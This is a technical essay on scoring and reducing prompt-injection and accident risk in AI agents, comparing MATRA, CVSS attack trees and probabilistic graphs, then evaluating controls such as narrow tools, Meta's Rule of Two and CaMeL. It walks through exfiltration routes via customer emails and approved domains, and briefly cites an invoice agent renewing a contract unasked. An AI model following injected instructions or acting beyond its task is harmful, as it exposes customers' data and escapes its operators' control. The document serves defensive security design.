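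An accident has no attacker, so capability fit does not apply. The analyst instead estimates how likely the event is to happen by itself, and this estimate sets an upper limit on the route's likelihood.

### Ratings for the booking company

In the customer-data theft, the attacker is a customer with low capability. The impact is high because of the legal consequences of disclosing personal data. By default, the likelihood of both objectives is also high, which gives a risk of 3 × 3 = 9.

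Turning on the sandbox and cutting off its network access would block the shell route, but email and Telegram's automatic image loading lie outside the sandbox. The most likely route for getting data out would still rate high for likelihood, so the risk would stay at 9.

The rating falls to 3 when the developer restricts outgoing email to approved recipients and removes data-carrying links from the assistant's replies. Manipulating the model remains just as likely, because the assistant still has to read customers' emails, but every way of getting data out now has a low likelihood. The lower of the two objectives' likelihoods is therefore low, which scores 1, and the rating is 1 × 3 = 3.

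| Harm | Source | Default risk | Added control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Customer | 9 | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Customer | 9 | Approved recipients and cleaned replies | 3 |
| Database overloaded | Competitor | 9 | Limits on queries | 3 |
| Paid bookings cancelled | Accident | 6 | Read-only database login | 3 |

The mistaken cancellation starts with a score of 6 because a wrong command is moderately likely. A read-only login doesn't change that likelihood, but it makes a successful write unlikely.

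A high-impact harm cannot score below 3 in this system, however good the controls are. Eight of the booking company's nine harms have a high impact, so those eight can only score 3, 6 or 9, and almost all of the differences between the nine scores come from likelihood. More controls may still help with a high-impact harm that scores 3, even though its score cannot fall any further.

### Checking the ratings

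The controls alone do not justify the theft's risk rating of 3. If a route has a high capability fit, its likelihood stays moderate even when its residual success is low, which gives a risk of 6. A rating of 3 is therefore possible only if every way of sending data out requires at least moderate skill. That is hard to reconcile with an attack that, as Van hamme and colleagues describe it, requires only a convincing message.

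The risk score of 3 also applies only to the customer. At least one way out must need exactly moderate skill, or the customer's low capability could not have produced the default rating of 9. Van hamme and colleagues list competitors among the people who might want the customer database and credit them with moderate capability, which is a high fit for that route. For a competitor, the same two controls would leave the likelihood at moderate and the risk at 6. The analyst should therefore score each harm for every plausible attacker and report the highest result.

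The overload rating has a similar problem. With a competitor as the attacker, it reaches 3 only if every heavy query requires high skill. But the example query only pairs the bookings table with itself, which takes one line. If writing that line counts as low or moderate skill, the remaining risk is 6.

The impact score for the mistaken cancellation is open to doubt. The business impact table rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the published score uses high because MATRA assigns each harm the highest impact across all sources. With the moderate rating, the default risk would be 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 6, and the read-only login would reduce it to 2.

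The sandbox is still a poor defence against the theft because two easy ways out remain. But readers need the ratings of the individual routes to know how firm a final score is. MATRA keeps these ratings in the tree, where others can check them.

The scores also make attacks and accidents look more comparable than they are. MATRA excludes attackers who have no motive or access before scoring, but it does not estimate how often the rest try. An attack's likelihood is therefore roughly its chance of success if somebody attempts it, while an accident's likelihood is its chance of happening. Serious errors that an assistant makes every few weeks may do more damage than a theft rated 9 if nobody attempts the theft.

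### Exploitability in the healthcare trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with controls attached to the steps they obstruct. They score the steps with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. For each step, they look for a similar flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and use its ratings. If several flaws match, they choose the easiest to exploit. If none matches, they adapt the ratings of a comparable flaw and record their reasons.

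The exploitability of a step is

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors have fixed values in version 3.1 of the standard:

| Factor | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *AV*, attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Any network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; local access 0.55; physical access 0.20 |
| *AC*, attack complexity | Whether success depends on special conditions | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
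| *PR*, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| *UI*, user interaction | Whether someone else must act | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

The easiest possible step has *E* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Requiring an ordinary user account lowers *E* to 2.84.

The rules for combining steps resemble MATRA's:

- For alternative steps, take the highest exploitability.
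- For joint steps, take the lowest.
- For ordered steps, take the lower of the preparation and the execution, after adjusting the execution's complexity.

The adjustment reflects the idea that a difficult preparation can leave the attacker in an awkward position for the next step. The execution gets low complexity if most of the possible preparations have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise, including in a tie. The execution's other three factors stay the same.

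Impact enters once, at the goal. Let *C*, *I* and *A* be the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, where 0 is none and 0.56 is high. Then

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

and the final score is impact plus path exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Adding impact at every step would count the same damage several times. It would also prevent the analyst from reusing a step, such as hijacking a user's session, in trees with different goals.

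In a toy example, an attacker can prepare in two ways. The easier way has low complexity and an exploitability of 2.8, and the harder way has high complexity and an exploitability of 1.6.

1. Either preparation is enough, so the preparation scores 2.8.
2. One preparation has low complexity and one has high, so the tie gives the execution high complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that its exploitability is then 2.1.
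3. The path scores the lower of 2.8 and 2.1, which is 2.1.
4. A high loss of confidentiality gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6.
5. The final score is 2.1 + 3.6 = 5.7.

### Comparing sets of defences

Before the team adds defences, 13 of the 15 attack branches across the three healthcare goals score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi say this is because they chose serious harms and attacks that are easy to launch over a network. They warn that equal scores do not mean equal risks. The initial scores are therefore of little use for choosing which branch to fix first, and the method is more useful for showing how defences change a score.

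The worked example is prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures. The attacker first needs control over what reaches the model, through a hijacked account, a hijacked computer, an authorised but malicious user, a stolen key or an intercepted session. Each defence changes one or more CVSS factors. For example, stronger login checks raise the privileges required, and human approval adds user interaction. Each defence also has a cost rank, from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

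| Defences | Preparation | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect against hijacked computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate text in the prompt | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

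Hardening all five entry points lowers the score the most. Also requiring human approval does not lower it further, because preparing the attack is already as hard as executing it with approval in place. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this result as a way to avoid using two controls for the same reduction, but they would still consider approval as a safeguard for serious clinical actions.

The result differs for attacks on the orchestrator, the software that assigns tasks to the model and its tools. Restricting and checking the tasks at execution lowers the path's score to 1.62, and also hardening the preparation does not lower it further. The best place for a defence therefore depends on the path, which a list of individually scored threats would not show.

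The exploitability score does not reflect some controls that matter in connected systems. Logging, alerts and regular key replacement do not make it harder for an attack to succeed once, so they leave the score unchanged. A team that ranked its spending by this score alone would have no reason to buy monitoring. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that these controls can reduce the damage, and treat them separately.

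The scores could also mislead other security staff, who know CVSS from vulnerability reports. According to the *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* from FIRST, which owns the standard, base scores describe properties of a flaw that are the same everywhere, and a separate group of metrics covers the user's own environment. But Nagaraja and Bahsi include local defences, such as a hospital's login checks, in the base formula, so a 5.3 from their trees can be compared with another score from the same trees, but not with the published score of a software flaw.

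### A tie that lowers the score

The tie rule can make a system look safer when an easy attack is still available. Suppose an attacker has two easy ways to prepare, and the execution needs only an ordinary account, so its exploitability is 2.84. The team then hardens one of the two preparations to high complexity. The vote is now tied, so the tie rule rates the execution as high-complexity too, and its exploitability falls to 1.62. With a high loss of integrity, the final score drops from 6.5 to 5.3.

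Yet an attacker who uses the untouched preparation faces the same execution as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi present this result as an illustration of their method, and describe choosing high complexity in a tie as conservative. In a risk assessment, that choice is optimistic, because higher complexity lowers the score.

Adding a way in can have the same effect. An execution with one easy preparation scores 2.84. If the team then discovers a second, difficult preparation, the tie lowers the execution's score to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the easy one.

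This matters for the booking company because anyone can send it an email. The healthcare tree places indirect injection, for example through a poisoned knowledge base, behind the same five ways in, but someone who can write to a source the model reads does not need to hijack an account. Suppose an analyst borrows the tree with all five ways in hardened and adds "send an email" as a sixth, with an exploitability of 3.89. Three of the six now have high complexity and three have low. Counting the tie as high complexity gives the execution a score of 2.22 and the path a final score of 5.9. Counting it as low would give a final score of 7.5, the same as with no defences.

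A simple fix is to score each preparation together with the execution that follows it, using that preparation's own complexity, and then take the highest score. The email route would then keep its score of 7.5 until the team addressed that route.

### Several routes to the same harm

Both methods represent a group of alternatives by its easiest member, so they ignore how chances accumulate. Suppose a customer's hidden instructions have a 30% chance of working through each of three routes: an attachment, the text of an email and a web page. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

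1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 65.7%.

Taking the maximum gives 30%. Closing one route reduces the true figure to 51%, and closing two reduces it to 30%. The maximum stays at 30% in both cases, so a team that relied on it would see no benefit from closing those routes.

The rule for joint steps, which takes the minimum, overstates the chance of success. If an attack needs two independent steps, each with a 30% chance, it succeeds in 9% of attempts, but the rule gives 30%. If an attack must achieve two objectives, each with three independent routes that have a 30% chance of success, the true chance is 65.7% × 65.7%, or about 43%, but the combined rule still gives 30%. The combined rule can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the shape of the tree.

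The three routes into the booking company may not be independent, because they all lead to the same model. A model that ignores hidden instructions in an attachment may well ignore them in an email. If one route works exactly when the others do, the overall chance is 30%. The analyst can narrow this range by testing the same text through different routes.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They advise looking at the full attack surface, or all the feasible routes, alongside the easiest one. A team can do this by reporting the number of open routes next to the rating. "Moderate, three routes" would become "moderate, one route" after the team closed two of them, which would show progress without claiming exact probabilities.

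For the sandbox, accumulation makes little difference. If each of three ways out works 80% of the time and an attacker can try all of them, at least one works 99.2% of the time. Closing the shell route lowers that only to 96%, so the rating should stay at 9.

### Harm in other systems

Neither method fully scores the spread of an attack or error. MATRA records effects on other systems mainly in the impact rating. The overload is rated high impact partly because the web application, payment worker and dashboard share the database, but it would get the same rating if it affected one important service instead of three. Van hamme and colleagues have demonstrated the method on a single agent, and expect it may need additions to represent paths between agents.

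Nagaraja and Bahsi leave out effects on external systems. CVSS 3.1 has a setting called scope, which indicates whether a flaw in one security domain can affect another. They set it to "unchanged" for every path because all three goals in their model lie within the healthcare assistant's domain. An attack that continued from the assistant into a hospital's billing system would get no extra points.

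Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest adopting version 4 of the standard, which is a partial improvement. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that this version rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for the vulnerable system and for subsequent systems. The ratings for subsequent systems would record damage elsewhere, but three ratings of none, low or high don't show which systems are affected or how many.

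With either method, an analyst can cover more of the spread by drawing a separate tree for each serious harm within the blast radius. At the booking company, one tree might have a false refund at its root. For that refund to happen, the model would have to produce a false booking record, the database would have to accept it, and the payment worker would have to pay without further checks. The analyst can then score the payment step like the others, whereas a single impact rating for "database corrupted" would have hidden it.

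In these longer trees, taking the minimum gives a path through five easy steps the same score as a path through one. This is reasonable when the later steps happen automatically, as they do when a payment worker acts on every record it finds, but it exaggerates the risk when the attacker could fail at each step.

### Probabilities on an attack graph

Probabilistic attack graphs handle both accumulation and distance. Each attack step gets a probability of success, given that its conditions hold, and software combines these probabilities along the graph. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for NIST, derive the probabilities from CVSS. They convert high attack complexity to 0.2, medium to 0.6 and low to 0.9. (The version of CVSS they used had three levels.)

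In one of their examples, an attacker can reach a database only through a web server. The attack on the web server has a probability of 0.2 and the attack on the database 0.6, so the chance of reaching the database is

0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The database flaw has a CVSS score of 8.5, which would put it near the top of many repair lists. But the graph shows that it adds only modest risk as long as the web server in front of it is hard to attack.

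They then add employees' computers, which can also reach the database. An employee visits a malicious website with a probability of 0.8, and the attack on the browser succeeds with a probability of 0.9. An attacker therefore reaches the database through an employee's computer with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43, more than three times the probability of reaching it through the web server.

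The two routes cannot simply be combined as if they were independent, because both end with the same attack on the database. If that attack fails for technical reasons, it fails whichever way the attacker arrived. The analyst should first calculate the chance that the attacker reaches either the web server or an employee's computer, which is

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.72) = 0.776,

and multiply by 0.6 once. The result is about 47%. Treating the two complete paths as independent would count the database attack twice and give 50%. The error is small here but can grow in a graph with many shared steps.

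A Bayesian attack graph tracks such dependencies. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) defines one as a directed graph with a local probability for each node. Software converts these into tables that give each node's probability for every state of the nodes before it. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) argue that this probabilistic approach suits attack graphs because nobody knows for certain what an attacker will do.

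Such a graph can also take account of evidence during an incident. In a constructed example, the booking company's analyst believes there is a 10% chance that a suspicious attachment has taken control of the assistant. The log then shows an email to an unknown address. Suppose this happens in 80% of successful attacks and on 2% of ordinary occasions. The chance of a compromise rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = about 82%.

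The analyst can use the new figure to update the figures for the database and the customers. MATRA has no comparable rule for updating its ratings, so the analyst would have to rate the affected routes again by hand.

Exact calculation becomes slow on large graphs. In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues tested an approximate method on artificial graphs with thousands of nodes and found its accuracy acceptable. Tests on artificial graphs can show that the calculation is feasible, but not that its results match real intrusions. The booking company's graph has around a dozen nodes, so exact calculation is practical.

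A probabilistic model can still score a machine by taking a maximum. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) builds a separate tree for each place where an attack might start, which keeps exact calculation fast, and then gives each machine the highest probability found for it in any tree. An operator can see from this which attack is most likely, but the score understates the chance that at least one of several attacks compromises the machine. A team using such a tool needs to know whether it displays the probability of the most likely attack or the probability that any attack succeeds.

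The greater difficulty is that the probabilities are based on judgement. Singhal and Ou chose 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 to convert complexity ratings into probabilities, and these values are not measured success rates. If high complexity meant 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2, the two-step path would have a probability of 0.06 or 0.18. Users have to estimate other inputs themselves, including the 0.8 for visiting a malicious website, and Singhal and Ou suggest a multiple-choice survey of the system administrator for this. The calculation is more careful than MATRA's, but both depend on expert opinion, which is easier to overlook when the result is a number such as 0.12 than when it is a rating such as "low".

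### A ranking or a number

The halting-problem proof by Shi and colleagues rules out a method that perfectly forecasts every agent's risk, but it does not rule out an estimate for one agent under stated conditions. The proof therefore does not support their further claim that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance.

Their own proposal also uses numbers. Before each action, the system divides its trust in the agent's information and intention by the potential damage of the action:

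safety margin = (*T<sub>B</sub>* × *T<sub>I</sub>*) / *R<sub>P</sub>*

The system runs an action if its margin is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the margin is below a lower one, and otherwise refers it to a person. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3, trust in the information is 0.5, and trust in the intention is 0.8. The product of the trust values is 0.4, and dividing it by the action's damage value gives the margin. An action with a damage value of 0.2 has a margin of 2 and goes to a person, while one with a damage value of 0.8 has a margin of 0.5 and is blocked. A team can estimate the damage value before the agent runs because it depends on what the permissions allow, but can't estimate the trust values until then.

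A coarse ranking is preferable when a number would rest mostly on guesses, which is the usual situation in early design. It is also enough when the order of the options stays the same across all plausible inputs. Suppose the booking company's developer can either close two of the three ways in or control the ways out, and can afford only one. Let *p* be the chance that hidden instructions work through any one way in, and *q* the chance that data still gets out past the new controls. If data otherwise always gets out and the ways in are independent, then

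- closing two ways in leaves a risk of *p*;
- controlling the ways out leaves a risk of [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>] × *q*.

The expression in brackets is never more than 3*p*, so controlling the ways out is better whenever *q* is below one third. This holds whether the model follows hidden instructions 5% of the time or 60%, so the developer can choose without knowing *p* and needs only a rough test of the outgoing controls.

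A numerical estimate is worth the extra work when several paths are about equally likely, when two sets of controls receive the same rating, or when the team has measured success rates for its own system. Comparing costs also requires one, since a rating of 6 does not mean twice the expected loss of a 3. The team should give the estimate as a range and vary each input in turn. If changing one input reverses the order of two paths, the team should measure that input next.

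## Choosing controls that break the paths

A designer can assume that the model has already followed a hostile instruction or made a serious mistake, and then ask what harm is still possible. The answer depends mainly on the software and permissions around the model, which the team controls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests its own controls this way, by inserting the harmful tool call directly rather than trying to persuade a model to make it. The tests cover 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Some of these attacks failed even without a defence, for example because the agent had not yet fetched the data that the attack needed.

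Input filters deal with an earlier part of the path. They scan text for hidden instructions before it reaches the model, which makes an injection less likely but puts no limit on the damage if one gets through. Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile emails and an attacker sends 200 different ones. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one email gets through is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> = 87%.

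Attackers can also learn from their failures. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes research in which attackers who adapted to each published defence got past every defence tested. No filter can catch the mistaken cancellation at the booking company, because it involves no hostile text. A cheap filter is still worth having, since it stops careless attacks and can raise an alert, but Van hamme and colleagues are right to rely mainly on limits to tools, networks and permissions.

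### What each control removes

The table lists the main controls by the link they cut or narrow. Network segmentation divides a network into zones with controlled connections between them. A circuit breaker is software that blocks further calls once the number of calls or their failure rate passes a set limit.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
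| Separate agent identity | Use of the owner's other permissions | Everything the agent's own account can do | One more account to manage per agent | The agent can still find the owner's login |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Later reuse, and use on other services | Misuse while the token is valid | A service to issue tokens; interrupted long jobs | An old permanent key still works |
| Read-only role | Changes to data | Theft and heavy queries | A separate route for legitimate changes | A login with write access stays in a file |
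| Query limits | Stalled databases and bulk copying | Slow theft through many small queries | Some large reports fail | The limit covers each query but not the daily total |
| Network segmentation | Direct connections to other zones | Misuse of permitted connections | Redesign and upkeep | A shared service bridges two zones |
| Outbound restrictions | Data sent to unapproved recipients | Data sent to approved ones | Delays for every new contact | The rule approves too broad a destination |
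| Output cleaning | Links that carry data out | Data written as ordinary text | Some useful links break | Another channel bypasses the cleaner |
| Spending cap | Runaway bills | Harm that costs little to cause | Legitimate work stops at the cap | Cost data arrives too late |
| Circuit breaker | Loops and retry storms | A single harmful action | False alarms interrupt work | The agent switches to another tool |
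| Reversible actions | Permanent loss of records | Disclosure, and effects elsewhere | Storage and delay | The same account can delete the backup |
| Human approval | Actions a person recognises as wrong | Harmful actions that look normal | Time and attention | People approve without reading |

For identities and tokens, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording the person, the running agent and the task separately. The agent exchanges a task token for short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular resource and action. Limiting a credential to one service would not be enough. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter a new contract.

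An agent can still do a lot of damage with a short-lived token. At the call rate of the runaway accounting agent that Help Net Security describes, an agent could make at least 3,750 calls before a 15-minute token expired. The team also needs separate ways to stop the agent and revoke its authority. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

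Keeping credentials away from the agent is often more effective than making them expire sooner. Mandiant's September report (2026) describes an attacker who hijacked an AI coding assistant's session on a developer's workstation. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, and the attacker then stole GitHub tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. Mandiant advises companies to keep raw keys and long-lived tokens out of reach of AI coding assistants, and to route workstations' package downloads through an internal registry. These measures would have removed two steps from the reported attack path, though a single case can't show how well they work elsewhere.

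Query limits need to cap the total number of records returned as well as the number per query. If the booking company has 20,000 customers and allows 100 records per query, an attacker can copy every customer's record with 200 queries. A narrow lookup tool is better. It could take the customer's verified address from the mail server and return only that customer's bookings, so the model could not request anyone else's.

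Spending caps often fail because billing data arrives too late. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud log records the start of a server or a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. InfoQ traces one $14,000 incident to permanent access keys stored on a server, and recommends rules that stop agents' accounts from starting expensive machines. A circuit breaker can also act before the bill arrives. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a limit of 1,000 calls an hour would have held the loss to roughly $3,300.

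The agent must not be able to edit the labels that output controls depend on. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant says that testers found AI-enabled systems where an attacker could change a document's classification. Software that blocks confidential files would then let that document out.

### An approved domain is not an approved destination

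In Mandiant's test, the assistant sent confidential code to the testers' GitHub account. The company had to approve GitHub's domain because the assistant managed code repositories and build pipelines. But the testers' account was on the same domain as the company's, and a firewall can usually read only the domain because encryption hides the rest of the request.

To stop the copy, a rule would have had to check which account was receiving the code. For example, the team could give the assistant a tool that sends code only to a fixed list of company accounts, using a credential the assistant can't replace with one from the conversation. If the assistant also has a shell, the team must block the shell's direct access to GitHub, or the assistant can run the ordinary command-line program with the testers' token. This approach follows OpenAI's advice to place each control as close as possible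 to the effect it limits.

Email has the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. At the booking company, the thief is a customer, so a list of approved recipients that lets the assistant answer customers also lets it answer him. The list breaks the path only if the company gives up automatic replies, which is another reason to doubt the low rating the theft gets once such a list is in place. The narrow lookup tool avoids the problem because the reply can contain only the recipient's own bookings.

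For every approved destination, the analyst should therefore ask who else can open an account or read messages there. File-sharing sites and chat services need the same check as GitHub.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some designs prevent a dangerous combination of permissions instead of limiting each one separately. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
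- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of them within one session. If a task needs all three and cannot continue in a new session with an empty context, the agent needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta presents this as a temporary rule until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

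The booking assistant has all three properties, because it reads strangers' mail, queries the customer database and sends replies. The developer could remove any one of them:

- Without A, the assistant would read mail only from trusted senders, which rules out most customer support.
- Without B, it could answer general questions about the service but not look up a booking.
- Without C, it could look up bookings and draft replies, but the developer would have to send them.

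The last option suits the business best, but it requires more than switching off the email tool. C also covers the assistant's shell, which can change the database, and its replies to the developer through Telegram, which fetches images automatically.

An agent can also change its combination during a session. In Meta's example, it starts by browsing the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch must be one-way, because text from the web is still in the prompt. Long-term memory causes a similar problem between sessions. A new session isn't clean if it loads notes based on a stranger's email, so the designer has to count those notes under A.

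Willison welcomes the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft. But in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, he objects to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Cline's sorting agent supports his objection. A reviewer might have decided that it lacked B because the code it could read was public, yet the shared cache led to the release credentials. Whether an agent has B therefore depends on everything it can reach, including through other systems.

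An agent that satisfies the rule can still make mistakes, such as cancelling paid bookings, even when its prompt contains no untrusted text. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the permissions it needs.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent work with untrusted text without letting the text choose its actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

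1. A planning model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a set form, such as an email address.
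4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

These labels are what CaMeL calls capabilities. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were references that carried permission to use a file.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which the agent reads messages in a chat channel, finds Bob's email address and sends him the text "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker may have posted a message there with instructions to delete files. The second model might try to follow them, but it has no tools, and its answer can't add a step to the program. The attacker can still post a false address for Bob, in which case the program would run the correct steps but send the message to the wrong person. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, but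 the labels do if a policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source.

In the booking theft, CaMeL could label each booking as readable only by the developer and the customer who made it. A policy would then block any email that would send one customer's records to another customer. A hidden instruction could still spoil the wording of a reply.

CaMeL suits tasks that the planner can lay out in advance. If the developer's standing request is to answer support mail, the planner has to write steps for lookups, changes and complaints before it knows what a customer wants. The program can branch on a category that the second model extracts, but customers can then influence which branch runs. Every branch therefore has to be safe for any customer to trigger.

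### CaMeL's results

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo as eliminating nearly all prompt injection attacks while keeping task performance comparable. A later comparison confirms the security result but found a much higher cost. For *SecureClaw* (2026), the researchers ran CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark, using an adapter:

- None of 629 attacks succeeded.
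- CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw, the researchers' own system.
- With attacks present, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks (31%), compared with 356 (57%) for SecureClaw.

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the three systems compared. If the 629 attacks were independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. But they are fixed examples, so the result is weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform against an attacker who studies a particular set of policies. The completion figures are less reliable because the team was testing a competing design through an adapter that may have caused some failures. CaMeL's actual effect on task completion probably varies with the planning model and the type of task.

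Later work tries to reduce that drawback or extend the guarantee. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which tracks data flow without splitting the agent into a planner and a separate reader. It blocked every AgentDojo injection in all but one trial, with completion rates in a similar range to CaMeL's. In that trial, the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. The policy allowed users to see public reviews, so this was arguably a scoring error.

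Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation. CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so it may discover a forbidden step only after a long and expensive run. It also has no natural way to express rules about a whole task, such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a graph of possible states and checks every path through it before the agent calls any tool. One of their rules is

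**AG**(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)).

**AG** means "in every state on every path", and "tainted" marks a value influenced by an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount an untrusted source could have influenced. If a program breaks a rule, the checker produces an example path that breaks it, and the planning model uses that path to repair the program. The checker treats each loop as if it could continue or stop after any round, so it can reject safe programs.

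Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to fit into this design. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo plans. The plan has to cover what might appear on the screen, so the approach requires more planning as the environment becomes less predictable.

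### Usefulness and approval fatigue

These results give some support to the objection that strict limits make an agent less useful. In the SecureClaw comparison, SecureClaw and Progent completed the same number of ordinary tasks, and CaMeL completed about half as many. But SecureClaw and Progent also restrict what an agent can do, so how much usefulness an agent loses depends on which limits a team chooses.

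A system can also refer a blocked action to a person instead of abandoning the task, but people then have to review the requests for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gave all the agents in its comparison this option. Agents that tracked where data came from, which made their security rules more precise, needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than a basic agent without tracking, and completed the same share of tasks. These results come from a benchmark, so the reduction in a real office could be different.

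Reducing the number of approval requests matters because people who see many harmless requests tend to start approving them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Suppose the developer has to approve each of the booking assistant's 50 daily updates, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Cutting the requests by a factor of 2.6 leaves about 19 a day and, if the harmful ones still reach the developer, makes one in 385 harmful. The developer has less to read but still sees hundreds of harmless requests for each harmful one.

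Meta says its own rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning. The benchmark measures how many requests an agent makes but not how often people approve harmful ones, so it supports reducing requests without showing how many are too many. A team can measure how often its own reviewers approve requests they should reject by occasionally inserting harmless test requests.

OpenAI recommends that each approval request show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar tool is not enough. Ordinary software should produce this description from the actual tool call. If the model writes it, an attacker who controls the model can make a theft look like a routine reply. Approving only the final step leaves earlier steps unchecked. For example, an agent that has already read private records may disclose them by another route while its email waits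 for approval.

OpenAI warns that inconvenient controls can push people towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI benefits when companies adopt the agents it sells, but the concern is plausible. If the booking assistant refuses routine lookups, the developer may paste customers' records into another chatbot. Microsoft also lists slower responses, added complexity and the work of reviewing and approving actions among the drawbacks of its recommendations.

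### What to do first on a small budget

A team that can't implement every control should start with choke points, the links that many serious paths share, such as the booking company's production login. The developer could move the login off the workstation and give the assistant two narrow tools instead, one that looks up the sender's booking and one that cancels a booking only if it is unpaid. The table compares this change with three alternatives.

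| Change | Theft by email | Theft by malware | Overloaded database | Paid bookings cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the login with two narrow tools | Limits it to the sender's own bookings | Removes the stolen login | Prevents free-form queries | Prevents most cases |
| Approve recipients and clean replies | Works only without automatic replies | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Scan attachments | Makes one way in less likely | No effect | No effect | No effect |
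| Delay refunds and notices by a day | No effect | No effect | No effect | Leaves time to correct the records |

The narrow tools affect all four harms. A read-only login cut the number of systems open to unauthorised writes from 11 to 7, but it would leave the theft possible. The narrow tools work only if they run under an account that neither the assistant nor malware on the workstation can control, and they don't solve the problem of a payment that hasn't reached the database yet.

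A choke point concentrates risk as well as control. If a gateway holds the credentials for every service, anyone who takes it over gets all of them. This is why servers running LiteLLM attracted thieves. The gateway therefore needs stricter access controls and faster updates than the systems behind it.

Irreversible actions come next, because a team can repair most other errors later. The company can hold refunds for a day, mark bookings as cancelled instead of deleting them, and require approval for unusual payments. Nobody can recall data that an outsider has read, so the main protection against disclosure is to limit what the agent can read. In a plant, where a wrong command can cause physical damage within minutes, independent trips should come before any of these measures.

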